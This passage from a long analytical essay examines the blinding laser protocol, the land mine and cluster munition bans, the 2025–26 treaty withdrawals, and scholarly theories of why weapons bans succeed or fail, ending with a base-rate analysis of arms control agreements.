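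Rangefinders and similar devices remain legal, but Article 2 requires states to take "all feasible precautions" against permanent blindness, including training their troops. Britain and the United States had resisted a prohibition that applied directly to soldiers, because they feared war crimes charges against soldiers who blinded someone by accident. The German delegation answered that the conference should worry more about the victims of blinding than about possible defendants.

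The protocol also allows states to develop, make and store the banned weapons. Ten states wanted to forbid production, but four objected that this would require inspections and that there was no time to negotiate them. Austria proposed that the parties consult one another about suspected violations, but the conference ran out of time for that too. In 2006 the parties to the CCW agreed on consultations and voluntary reports covering the whole convention, but did not create an inspectorate.

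Article 4 defines blindness awkwardly, setting the threshold at 20/200 vision, which means seeing at 20 feet what a healthy eye sees at 200. Eye specialists told the delegates that this scale measures blurring, like that caused by cataracts, whereas a laser destroys patches of the retina. Some delegations insisted on a number anyway so that they could tell when someone had broken the rule.

In November 1995 an American army lawyer wrote that the protocol's negotiators had meant to prohibit only mass blinding and had not made it illegal to blind an individual enemy soldier. Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Lane Evans protested that this reading would make the protocol meaningless. Defense Secretary William Perry rejected it in May 1996. He also said that the Pentagon would not spend money developing weapons it could not use, although the protocol allowed their development.

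### Compliance since 1995

The protocol entered into force on 30 July 1998. vLex's *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, an undated copy of the UN treaty record, lists 109 parties, including China, Russia and, since 2009, the United States.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof considers the ban the most successful one on a new type of weapon, although she argues against using it as a precedent. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015), she writes that no signatory has ever violated it and that no state has used permanently blinding lasers in armed conflict. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the American reports from the Iran-Iraq war, unless it excludes rangefinders that soldiers turned on people. No confirmed violation has come to light since 2015.

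Two weeks after her article, China's military newspaper reported that the army was updating its "blinding laser weapons", which it said were mainly used to blind targets at short range. The newspaper may have used "blind" to mean "dazzle", as military writers often do. Outsiders cannot easily find out without inspectors, and the protocol would allow China to own the weapons either way.

Governments have made many complaints about lasers aimed at their ships and aircraft. The table gives some of the best known.

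| Date | Accused | Target | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1997 | Russian merchant ship | Canadian military helicopter | Eye injuries to two people on board; the Pentagon could not prove the source |
| March 2003 | North Korea | Two American helicopters | No injuries |
| Spring 2018 | Chinese base in Djibouti | American transport aircraft | Minor eye injuries to two pilots |
| February 2022 | Chinese warship | Australian patrol aircraft | No injuries reported |
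| February 2023 | Chinese coast guard | Philippine coast guard ship | Temporary blindness among the crew |
| July 2025 | Chinese warship | German aircraft over the Red Sea | Crew broke off the mission |
| November 2025 | Russian ship *Yantar* | British patrol aircraft | No injuries reported |

China denied wrongdoing each time and said in 2023 that its coast guard had only been measuring distance and speed. American officials suspected that North Korea had used a ZM-87, which would mean that some of these weapons had left China before or after the ban.

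None of these incidents clearly violates Protocol IV. They happened outside active fighting, and nobody has shown that the lasers were designed to blind permanently. But they show that the ban has not created a taboo against pointing lasers at pilots. Armed forces that dazzle a crew accept the risk of injuring their eyes, and the victims have little basis for complaint under the protocol beyond the general duty to take precautions.

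Many more cases involve civilians with laser pointers. The US aviation regulator counted 4,470 laser strikes on aircraft in 2026 by mid-September (Washenko, 2026, *FAA says laser strikes on aircraft fell for the third consecutive year*). The US Air Force decided to issue protective eyewear after a rise in such incidents (Cohen, 2023, *Air Force to issue protective eyewear as laser pointer incidents surge*). Campaigners predicted in the 1990s that cheap lasers would spread to criminals and terrorists. Lasers did spread widely, but through shop sales, which the protocol does not regulate.

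Armies have adopted lasers powerful enough to destroy objects. In August 2026 the American military used one to shoot down three drug cartel drones in Texas (Stone 2026, *US military uses laser to down 3 Mexican cartel drones near border*). Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* notes that a state may not use a laser designed to blind a soldier but may use one that burns him to death. An earlier Just Security article argues that progress in treating blindness also weakens the ICRC's case that the injury is uniquely permanent. Supporters of the ban can reply that a soldier blinded today still cannot count on a cure, but the objection is a good reason not to base a permanent rule on current medicine.

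### A model for other bans?

Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum written with a Harvard law clinic, argues that governments should ban autonomous weapons as they banned blinding lasers. It says that in both cases governments faced a weapon that would spread quickly, offended many people, and was of disputed legality. It suggests that the stigma created by the ban may help explain why even states outside the protocol have not made or used blinding lasers.

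A memo from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2014) stresses the role of the Martens Clause, which appears in several treaties on war. Where no specific treaty applies, the clause keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Campaigners used it to object to blinding before any treaty mentioned lasers, and they now use it against autonomous weapons.

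Crootof replies that blinding lasers were unusually easy to give up. She lists twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed, based on her own survey of past bans and on Watts's. They include low effectiveness of the weapon, available alternatives, a clear scope and detectable violations. She finds that only one, an active public campaign, favours a ban on autonomous weapons. Governments banning blinding lasers knew what they were giving up, and they kept lasers for aiming and dazzling. Autonomous weapons can react faster than people and work where people could not survive, so no substitute does the same job.

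The record from 1995 strongly supports her on military utility. Human Rights Watch itself concluded, after interviewing people in the American programmes, that the weapons had "very limited" military use. Smoke and dust weakened the beam, and the operator could not easily tell whether he had hit anyone. To work against a sniper's scope, the laser had to line up almost exactly with it. Long-range guided weapons already did most of what the laser was meant to do on a large battlefield. The Pentagon official Jan Lodal said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding. The army ordered the LCMS before it had written tactics for it.

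But the weapon's low utility does not explain the timing. The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out* quotes a Pentagon spokesman who said that the LCMS had little value and that its backpack left a soldier unable to carry anything else. The army signed the contract even though it already knew about the weight, which had made the weapon fail early field tests. Perry's policy was the change between 31 August and 5 October, and he adopted it after months of criticism from Congress and campaigners. An army official quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Optical warfare* blamed the weapon's end on the public stigma of laser weapons.

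Parts of the armed forces still wanted lasers. The Marine Corps ranked a laser weapon fourteenth among 29 kinds of equipment it needed for close combat, and special operations troops had their own requirement. Without the campaign, the army would probably have bought at least some LCMS weapons, although its long record of cancelled projects makes it doubtful that it would have bought all 2,500.

Crootof's point about dazzlers needs a similar qualification. American troops used them in Iraq about a decade after the ban, but in 1995 many experts doubted that a safe dazzler was possible. Governments therefore gave up blinding lasers without knowing whether dazzlers would be a good substitute. At the time, they could count only on guided weapons and ordinary guns to replace the lasers.

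Self-interest also helped the campaign. When the Pentagon announced the end of the LCMS, its spokesman said that the United States had a chance to stop the spread of "a new and dangerous weapon". American troops relied heavily on binoculars, night sights and laser rangefinders, and the Marine Corps warned that enemy lasers could make it dangerous even to look towards the enemy. A Chinese company was already offering such a laser for sale. The ICRC's experts had argued that rich countries would keep the weapon to themselves for twenty or thirty years at most. The United States therefore had reason to keep the weapon from others, as Britain had with bombing in 1907, but this time the other states developing it saw little to gain by refusing a ban.

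The case is therefore better evidence that a campaign can stop a weapon of modest value than that a ban can hold back a decisive one. Perry did cancel a weapon that the protocol arguably allowed, which suggests that the norm was broader than the protocol's text. But nobody has tested the norm in a war where blinding the enemy would have brought a large advantage.

The negotiators also narrowed the ban to get it adopted. At a 2022 event held by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, Michael Matheson, who had led the American delegation, said that the narrow scope helped persuade reluctant states. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch said that governments had since avoided discussing the protocol in depth because they feared reopening it. A ban on autonomous weapons, which governments have discussed in the same forum, would be harder to narrow. Delegates in 1995 could distinguish a blinding weapon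 from a rangefinder by its purpose, but Crootof notes that states do not agree on what distinguishes a fully autonomous weapon from systems they already use. Human Rights Watch answers that the revolutionary nature of autonomous weapons makes a ban more urgent. That may be so, but their revolutionary nature also gives the states developing them a reason to refuse a ban.

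## Land mines and cluster munitions: renounced, then taken back

The Vienna conference that banned blinding lasers in October 1995 could not agree on land mines, which armies had used for decades. Two years later 122 countries signed a complete ban on antipersonnel mines, and in 2008 more than a hundred agreed to ban cluster munitions. Most countries that joined these treaties have kept to them. But between December 2025 and February 2026 five NATO countries bordering Russia left the mine treaty, and Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty until its war ends.

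### What the treaties ban

An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on it, pulls a tripwire or comes too close, whether that person is a soldier or a farmer. It may stay dangerous for decades after a war. The 1997 treaty does not cover mines that only a vehicle can set off, or charges that a soldier fires on seeing the target. The treaty prohibits the Russian MON-50, which throws 540 steel balls in one direction, only when the victim triggers it, according to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the yearly report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines.

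A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters bomblets, or submunitions, over a wide area. Many fail to explode and then lie on the ground like mines. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each weighs over four kilograms and can find a single target and disable itself. European armies could therefore keep some guided anti-tank shells as a partial substitute.

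### Why so many states joined

Armies valued mines because they were cheap, slowed an attack, and guarded ground that a defender had too few soldiers to watch. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep them, especially for Korea. But in 1996 the ICRC, which was campaigning for a ban, published a retired British brigadier's study of mines in 26 conflicts since 1940. He found little evidence that mines had decided any war. He also found that armies rarely mapped and marked them as their own manuals required. Dozens of officers endorsed his conclusions.

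Campaigners against mines, unlike the opponents of blinding lasers, could also point to a large number of victims. In the 1990s they estimated that mines killed or injured about 26,000 people a year. The figure was rough, but most of the victims were clearly civilians, many of them in countries such as Cambodia and Angola.

The CCW worked by consensus, so the states that relied on mines could block a ban there. In 1996 its members only tightened an existing protocol on how armies may use mines. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, ended a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return within fourteen months to sign a ban. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes a coalition of small and middle powers that worked with campaign groups and avoided the UN's consensus rules. Some campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons favour the same approach.

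The coalition could write a strict text because it did not need the consent of the great powers. The United States asked to exempt Korea and mines that protect anti-tank mines, and stayed out when the other governments refused. The mine treaty took effect on 1 March 1999. Norway began similar talks on cluster munitions after Israel scattered bomblets across southern Lebanon in 2006, and governments adopted the cluster convention in Dublin in May 2008.

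Many of the members gave up little, because they had no plans to use either weapon. Finland is a better test, because its army planned to use mines to defend its border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia. It stayed out of the mine ban treaty until 2012 while it bought replacement weapons, then destroyed about a million mines by the end of 2015. Politicians overrode the army's preference there, as they did in Britain in 2008, when the army wanted to keep some of its cluster munitions but the prime minister, Gordon Brown, decided against it.

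### Who stayed out

The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and the two Koreas never joined either treaty. Cuba, Egypt, India, Iran, Pakistan and South Korea have told the UN that they support the mine treaty's humanitarian aims but have special security needs. States with hostile neighbours and large armies were less willing to renounce mines from the beginning, which suggests that the threats a state faces affect its decision.

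Even so, most of them were reluctant to oppose the ban openly. No country voted against the mine treaty in the UN General Assembly's yearly vote until Russia did so in 2023. In 2024, 173 countries voted in favour, 14 abstained, and Russia was again the only country to vote against.

The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992 and promised in June 2022 not to transfer any. It broke with that policy in November 2024, when it announced the first of two deliveries of the mines to Ukraine. Between July 2023 and October 2024, it had announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine (Human Rights Watch, 2025).

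### What the bans achieved

| | Mine treaty | Cluster convention |
|---|---|---|
| Members in late 2026 | 162 | 112 |
| Stocks that members destroyed | More than 55 million mines | 1.49 million munitions, holding 179 million submunitions |
| Members that have left | 5 | 1 |
| Recorded casualties in 2025 | 6,929, including other explosives left over from war | 1,063, from attacks and remnants |

The treaties have succeeded most clearly in reducing stocks. In December 2023 Peru became the last member of the cluster munitions convention to finish destroying its declared stocks, according to ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information service. But Greece and Ukraine missed their deadlines for destroying mines by more than a decade, and Ukraine still reported having nearly 3.4 million. More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines. In 2025 ICBL-CMC listed 12 that might still make them,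 but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea seemed to be doing so.

The record on use differs between the two treaties. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports no confirmed use of cluster munitions by any member since 2008. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, all outside the convention, used the weapons between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Mines Action Canada reports at least 927 cluster munition casualties in Ukraine in 2025, about 87 per cent of the world total.

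ICBL-CMC found that Ukraine, a member of the mine treaty, had used mines in 2024 and 2025. Thailand accuses Cambodia, also a member, of laying mines along their border, where several Thai soldiers lost a foot or leg in July and August 2025. A British mine expert judged from photographs that the mines had been in the ground for a few months at most. Cambodia says they were old and lay on its own side of the border. The treaty has no inspectorate to settle the dispute.

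Casualties fell below 4,000 in some years of the early 2010s but have risen since. Myanmar recorded 1,891 in 2025 and Syria 1,602, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The two countries, neither of which has joined the treaty, account for half of the total. In Syria, many of the victims were people returning home after the war. The treaty also has little influence over rebel groups, whose home-made mines caused more casualties in 2024 than any other type. But casualties from factory-made antipersonnel mines tripled between 2020 and 2024, to 1,540, so states that kept the weapon are also partly responsible.

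Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes the 2025 casualties partly to new use, production and acquisition of mines. The European withdrawals can have contributed almost nothing to those casualties, because the first took effect only on 27 December 2025.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the mine treaty. They said that "the security situation in our region has fundamentally deteriorated" and that their forces needed more freedom to choose weapons. Finland followed on 1 April. Its prime minister said that the country was "not currently facing an immediate military threat" but wanted to prepare for changes in its security. Withdrawal takes effect six months after a member gives notice.

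| State | Gave notice | Left the treaty | Plans for new mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | No production plan listed by ICBL-CMC in 2025 |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | No production plan listed by ICBL-CMC in 2025 |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Announced production in 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | A million mines, made in Finland |
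| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Deliveries in the millions under discussion |

By July 2026, Poland's army was consulting manufacturers about anti-personnel mines, and Belma, a company in Bydgoszcz, wanted to make them, according to the Polish news site Geekweek Interia (*Miny przeciwpiechotne wracają. Firma z Bydgoszczy chce ich produkować miliony*). *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026) describes Finland's plan, made public in October, to restart domestic production and make about as many mines as it destroyed a decade earlier.

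The armed forces did not lead this change everywhere. In January 2024 Latvia's armed forces advised against leaving the treaty. Their commander said there were "far more efficient and modern weapon systems than landmines", and argued that mines did little against mechanised infantry and that guarding minefields would take too many soldiers. Estonia's commander told parliament in December 2024 that the country could be defended without leaving. The Finnish Defence Forces had said in 2022 that they did not consider the mines a necessary capability. These statements show that these armed forces thought they had adequate substitutes, though they do not prove that the later decisions were wrong.

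*Från umbärlig till nödvändig?* ("From dispensable to necessary?"), a study by the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI), examines why Finland changed its mind. It lists political shifts in the United States and Finland, and Finland's population and economy, but gives most weight to Finland's new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics, based on the war in Ukraine. By 2024 Russia was often attacking there with small groups of men on foot, and antipersonnel mines are more useful against them than against the armoured columns the Latvian commander had in mind. The mines had therefore become more useful militarily, and the threat had also grown.

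At least 22 other members, the African Group at the UN, the ICRC and the UN secretary-general expressed concern, and 101 Nobel laureates signed a statement about the growing danger to civilians from mines and cluster munitions. Overton (2026) warns in *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines* that Finland's mines would endanger civilians and weaken humanitarian law. But ICBL-CMC itself calls the other members' public reaction "relatively muted". The five states had seemed loyal to the treaty until shortly before they left. In October 2024, six months before it announced its departure, Finland joined the other Nordic countries in reaffirming their commitment to the treaty.

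### Lithuania and the cluster convention

Lithuania's parliament had already approved withdrawal from the cluster munitions ban in July 2024, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. The government argued that Russia used the weapons freely and that Lithuania needed them to stop a large attack. The ICRC said that no state had previously renounced a global humanitarian treaty. At least 47 countries condemned the decision. An official paper for the 2026 review conference, Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026), describes the withdrawal more neutrally, as an exercise of national sovereignty.

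Campaigners believe the first exit encouraged the others. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) includes a warning of "a wider domino effect". The timing fits this view, since the four defence ministers made their recommendation twelve days after Lithuania left the cluster convention. But all five countries border Russia and were watching the war in Ukraine, so they might have acted without Lithuania's example. Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Finland had never joined the cluster convention, and no member except Lithuania has left it. The Pacific island state of Vanuatu joined in September 2025.

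### Ukraine's "suspension"

Ukraine joined the mine treaty in 2006 but has struggled to comply with it since Russia invaded in 2022. Russia has used at least 13 types of antipersonnel mine there. Human Rights Watch found that rockets had scattered mines in and around the Russian-held city of Izium in 2022, causing at least 11 civilian casualties. The evidence pointed to Ukrainian forces, and Ukraine promised to investigate. By early 2025 its soldiers were posting videos of drones dropping home-made mines and of American artillery shells that each hold 36 mines. The scale of this use is unclear.

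As late as June 2025 Ukraine told other members of the treaty that it was complying. On 18 July it notified the UN that it had decided to "suspend the operation" of the treaty until the war ends. Its explanation is based on a rule of international law that lets states suspend some treaties after a fundamental change of circumstances. Ukraine says it renounced mines while relying on a 1994 promise by Russia, Britain and the United States not to use force against it.

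ICBL-CMC replies that the mine treaty applies "under any circumstances", permits no exceptions, and was meant for exactly this kind of war. Ukraine could not lawfully leave during the war either, because a member that is at war when its six months' notice runs out remains bound until the fighting ends. These are strong legal arguments, but the treaty has no court to enforce them. In April 2025 the deputy director of a Ukrainian demining centre dismissed the moral argument: "Moral considerations have no place when defending oneself." The government has been more cautious, claiming an exception for the duration of the war without rejecting the rule itself.

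### Does regulation unwind?

One claim about weapons law is that governments rarely deregulate a weapon once they have regulated it. A simple count of withdrawals from the two treaties supports this. Five of the 167 states that ever joined the mine treaty (3 per cent) have left, as has one of the 113 that joined the cluster convention. The five also remain parties to the CCW's protocol on mines, which requires, for example, that mines be detectable and that those scattered from a distance disarm themselves. They have moved from a ban to restrictions, so mines are still regulated in those states.

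The mine treaty has kept 97 per cent of its members but lost most of those that expect to need mines. Six NATO countries have a land border with Russia. All six belonged to the treaty at the start of 2025, and only Norway remains a member.

### Does restraint last only while the threat is low?

The withdrawals and Ukraine's conduct support this second claim, but the timing shows that threat was not the only cause. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022, yet the five stayed in the treaty until 2025. By then they had three more years of battlefield evidence and, as FOI's study suggests, a different government in Washington to consider. Scharre and Lamberth observe that some arms agreements work for a time and then collapse when technology or politics changes, and in this case both had changed.

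The rule on withdrawal also encouraged governments to leave early, because a country that waited for an invasion would have been unable to leave the treaty, as Ukraine was. Finland's departure while it faced no immediate threat makes sense under that rule. A treaty may therefore lose members because they fear a war, long before one starts.

Norway is the clearest counter-example. It borders Russia, but it stayed in the treaty and joined other members in objecting to the withdrawals. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, argued in April 2025 that abandoning the treaty would weaken the stigma against mines and make it easier for others to use them. But Norway's border with Russia is short and remote, so its army probably needs mines less than Finland's does. Sweden also stayed in and interprets the treaty strictly, which FOI expects to complicate its close military cooperation with Finland.

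Outside Europe, Lebanon joined the mine treaty in the same period despite its recent war with Israel, perhaps because it has so many mines and bomblets to clear from its own land. Thailand fought Cambodia in 2025 and used cluster munitions, which it had never renounced. It had renounced antipersonnel mines, and it responded to the ones it blamed on Cambodia by filing a complaint under the treaty. Campaigners found new mine use on that border but could not confirm who was responsible. If Thailand kept its promise not to use mines, it did so in a short war that never threatened its survival.

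## How scholars have counted and explained the cases

Most members of the mine treaty have stayed in it, but five of the six NATO countries that border Russia have left. Both people who expect states to show restraint and people who don't can cite that record. Several scholars have therefore compared many cases. Some explain why new ways of fighting spread slowly or why some bans last, and others list technologies that people have gone without.

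### Money and organisation

Michael Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity concerns which military innovations armed forces are able to adopt. *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review of his 2010 book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, describes the theory's two variables. "Financial intensity" is how much money a state needs to adopt an innovation, and the "organizational capital" required is how far an armed force must change itself to use it. The higher either is, the fewer states adopt the innovation and the longer they take. Horowitz treats an innovation as a whole system for applying force, so a navy that buys an aircraft carrier has not yet adopted carrier warfare.

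| Innovation | Cost | Organisational change | Who adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier warfare | High | High | Very few navies |
| Nuclear weapons | High | Low | Major powers first, then others as the cost fell |
| Suicide bombing | Low | High | Al-Qaeda, but not older groups such as the Provisional IRA |

After the Second World War, more navies acquired aircraft carriers than became able to fight with them. Most naval powers dropped out of the competition, relied on the United States or looked for ways to sink carriers. Submarines and anti-ship missiles became far more popular than carriers. The navies that chose these weapons had found a substitute, as the Pentagon had when it dropped the nuclear ramjet.

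Nuclear weapons require a lot of money but little reorganisation. A state can build a programme gradually, and even a crude bomb gives it great power. Horowitz expected the financial barrier to fall as knowledge spread and more scientists gained nuclear experience. He also found that many countries able to build a bomb chose American protection instead and accepted alliance obligations in return. That choice explains more than cost does about why the countries that came closest to a bomb don't have one. No new nuclear power has appeared since North Korea's first test in 2006, although the financial barrier has been falling.

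In *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, Gilli and Gilli criticise how Horowitz tested the theory on suicide bombing. Horowitz compared 233 terrorist groups and concluded that less flexible groups were less likely to adopt it. He measured flexibility by age and counted every group's age up to 2006, so a group that formed in 1983 and broke up a year later counted as 23 years old. Of the 41 groups that adopted suicide attacks, 18 formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some of these may have formed intending to use suicide bombing, in which case their youth did not cause them to adopt it.

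Gilli and Gilli object more generally that Horowitz treated every group that did not adopt suicide bombing as unable to do so, when some may have had no use for it. They added a measure of how many armoured vehicles the enemy's army had, reasoning that groups facing well-protected targets gain more from suicide attacks. The key variable in Horowitz's theory then lost statistical significance in seven of their nine models. Horowitz replied that armoured vehicles have little to do with the police stations and bases that bombers usually attack. Gilli and Gilli admit that the measure is imperfect and accept that organisational obstacles slow other innovations, including drone warfare.

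Terrorist groups are a poor guide to navies, but the objection applies to states too. By the 1960s Sweden had the engineers and the money to build a nuclear bomb, but decided not to. A count that treated all non-adoption as incapacity would group Sweden with countries that could never have built one.

### What makes a ban last

Legal scholars have concentrated on weapons available to states and the rules against them. Watts proposes six criteria for what makes a weapon "regulation-tolerant" or "regulation-resistant". The most important is effectiveness, by which he mainly means the ability to reach an enemy that other weapons cannot, or to win a war. Incendiary weapons, for example, can reach soldiers inside fortifications, and despite long campaigns against them, the CCW only limits their use near civilians.

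His next two criteria are novelty and deployment. Watts finds that states have accepted rules on some new weapons and resisted rules on others. Weapons that armies have not yet deployed are somewhat easier to regulate. States resist bans on widely deployed weapons for a long time, though campaigners against mines and cluster munitions eventually won them.

Watts uses "medical compatibility" to mean whether military hospitals can treat a weapon's wounds with their usual methods. States readily banned weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays, because surgeons would have had to search for them by hand. Watts credits this criterion with "impressive predictive value", but his evidence better supports his other statement, that weapons causing unusual wounds are only marginally easier to regulate.

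The remaining criteria are disruptiveness and notoriety. Rulers often try to ban weapons that threaten their power, and nearly always fail. Poison is an exception, because it threatened rulers and yet states accepted a ban on it. Watts answers that poison disrupts politics, through assassination, more than it disrupts battle. This may be true, but it makes the criterion harder to test, because an analyst can explain away other exceptions the same way. Notoriety is the public's dislike of a weapon, which campaigners can increase.

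Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, sets a stricter test than whether states accept a rule. A successful ban, in her definition, is one that governments enact and that actually limits the weapon's use. She finds eight traits that make success more likely:

- The weapon causes unnecessary suffering.
- It cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians.
- It is ineffective.
- Other weapons can do the same job.
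- The ban is clear and narrow.
- Earlier rules covered this weapon or a similar one.
- The public is concerned and campaigners are active.
- Enough states, including those that make and use the weapon, are committed.

The twelve conditions that Crootof applied to blinding lasers combine this list with Watts's criteria. She assigns the traits no weights but treats some as more important than others. Campaigners say that nearly every weapon causes unnecessary suffering, so that claim does little to predict whether a ban will succeed. Most failed bans targeted extremely effective weapons that could do what nothing else at the time could. She quotes the scholar M. W. Royse, who wrote in 1928 that states restrict a weapon "in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness". She names gas and land mines as possible exceptions.

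Two of the traits are hard to use for prediction. Crootof calls state commitment the best indicator of success, but commitment is very close to the result she wants to explain. A ban can also create the traits that seem to have caused it. She notes that military manuals now call germ weapons indiscriminate, and that the mine treaty gets much of the credit for the stigma against mines. Someone who studies a ban decades later may therefore find a stigma and wrongly assume it came before the ban.

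Scharre and Lamberth divide the problem in two. They first ask whether states want restraint, which depends on the weapon's military value compared with its "perceived horribleness", including the type of injury, harm to civilians, the danger of setting off a crisis, and threats to the social order. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas, but they are so valuable that their owners keep them. Gas forces the enemy to fight in masks, but for most states the suffering it causes and the fear of retaliation outweigh that advantage.

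They then ask whether restraint is feasible. States need a clear rule that they are able to obey. They could not obey the submarine rules of the 1930s, because a submarine had no room for the crew of a merchant ship it was about to sink. States must also be able to see whether others are complying, which satellites sometimes make possible without inspectors. Agreement is also easier when it needs fewer states. The United States and the Soviet Union kept to some very complicated missile treaties, partly because only two states were involved and the rules applied in peacetime.

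| | Watts | Crootof | Scharre and Lamberth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Effectiveness | Ineffective weapon; other means available | Military value |
| Harm | Medical compatibility | Unnecessary suffering; indiscriminate effects | Horribleness |
| Timing | Novelty; deployment | Earlier rules | Earlier rules; changes over time |
| Politics | Disruptiveness; notoriety | Public concern; state commitment | Number of states needed |
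| The rule itself | | Clear and narrow | Clarity; ability to comply; verification |

All three accounts treat military usefulness as the main obstacle to a ban. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scholars drew their criteria largely from the same cases, and Scharre and Lamberth built on the other two accounts. The accounts also measure different outcomes. Watts cites the 1899 declaration on gas shells as evidence that states will accept rules on weapons they have not deployed. Scharre and Lamberth count it as a failure, because armies used gas sixteen years later. Both judgements are reasonable, but rules that states readily accept may still fail to keep a weapon off the battlefield.

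Events since these scholars wrote provide a better test. One of Crootof's exceptions rested on an American promise in 2014 to stop making or buying banned mines. Ten years later the United States was sending antipersonnel mines to Ukraine. In 2022 Scharre and Lamberth suggested that the war in Ukraine might make Russia's neighbours value mines again, and five of them left the treaty banning mines within four years. In both cases the general rule about military value predicted events better than the exception did.

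### Lists of technologies people went without

Matthijs Maas has compiled the widest list, which he describes as a survey of about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint and abandonment after development. It covers decisions that one actor made alone, decisions that several coordinated, and restraint that outsiders imposed. Examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, French hovertrains and OGAS, a planned Soviet computer network that a committee cancelled. Maas rates the strength of the restraint in each case by his own judgement.

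In his Verfassungsblog article, Maas gives varied reasons why technologies were not adopted, including political instability, quarrels within institutions and diplomatic bargaining. In some cases the people in charge thought the technology would not work, would cost too much or would duplicate something they already had. He finds sincere concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure in "a few cases". He still concludes that the record of restraint is better than one would expect from rational self-interest. To support that, he would need to know how often self-interest favoured a technology and people adopted it, and his list does not include those cases.

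AI Impacts avoids part of this difficulty by counting only people who gave up substantial value because of harm to others. It keeps a separate list of cases in which people seem to have misjudged their own interests, such as the slow start of nuclear weapons research early in the Second World War. This division resembles the one between declining a weapon and failing to adopt it.

AI Impacts has finished three case studies, all of civilian technologies. Its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from them, some of which are labeled speculative. One case is cooling the planet by putting particles in the upper atmosphere, which might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much. Climate scientists and activists have discouraged even small experiments. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on the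 subject, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years. AI Impacts infers that a few respected scientists can greatly influence a technology at an early stage.

American safety rules made nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build. With fewer plants, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, so blocking deployment also slowed development. Richard Price makes a similar argument about gas, which armies never refined as they did other weapons. The third study concerns trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. Officials get blamed for approving a harmful trial but not for blocking a useful one. AI Impacts concludes that social norms are especially strong when regulators can enforce them.

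These lessons apply only partly to weapons. The group's main doubt about its own cases is whether anyone was really tempted, because much of the benefit would have gone to the public rather than to the company or agency making the decision. A state that buys a useful weapon keeps most of the advantage and answers to no regulator, so a weapon is harder to give up than a power station.

### A base rate for arms control

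To work out how often restraint succeeds, a researcher needs failures as well as successes. Scharre and Lamberth come closest to providing both, in an appendix that lists 44 historical attempts at arms control and gives a verdict on 41. They could not judge the other three, which are ancient rules.

They code 16 of the 41 as successful and another nine as generally or largely successful, mostly with some violations. Four more had partial success, and two missile treaties worked during the Cold War and then collapsed. The remaining ten failed, collapsed or lasted only a short time. Counting the first two groups as successes gives

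25 ÷ 41 ≈ 61 per cent.

Only the 16 clear successes would give 39 per cent. Adding the partial and temporary successes would give 76 per cent.

Fifteen of these agreements did not require anyone to give up a type of weapon. They limited numbers or deployments, restricted nuclear tests or exports, kept weapons out of places such as Antarctica and the moon, or stated a general principle. The other 26 banned or restricted particular weapons and methods. The appendix does not record whether armies had already used these weapons, but the history of each one allows a rough division.

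Eleven of the 26 cases began before the weapon had seen much use in war. They cover exploding bullets, gas shells, bombs from balloons, the bombing of undefended towns, submarines (two entries), anti-satellite weapons, neutron bombs, undetectable fragments, intermediate-range missiles and blinding lasers. The other 15 began after the weapon had seen such use. They include the rules on expanding bullets, the later treaties on gas, and the bans on mines and cluster munitions.

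| How the cases are counted | Successes before use | Successes after use | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Scharre and Lamberth code them | 4 of 11 (36%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 15 of 26 (58%) |
| Both submarine entries moved to "after use" | 4 of 9 (44%) | 11 of 17 (65%) | 15 of 26 (58%) |
| Five bans on weapons in particular places added to "before use" | 9 of 16 (56%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 20 of 31 (65%) |
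| Partial and temporary successes included | 6 of 11 (55%) | 12 of 15 (80%) | 18 of 26 (69%) |
| Four doubtful successes recoded as failures | 3 of 11 (27%) | 8 of 15 (53%) | 11 of 26 (42%) |

The submarine entries are hard to classify because governments first discussed limits before 1914 but agreed to most of them after submarines had sunk thousands of ships. The five bans on weapons in particular places all succeeded, but states gave up little by keeping nuclear weapons off the seabed.

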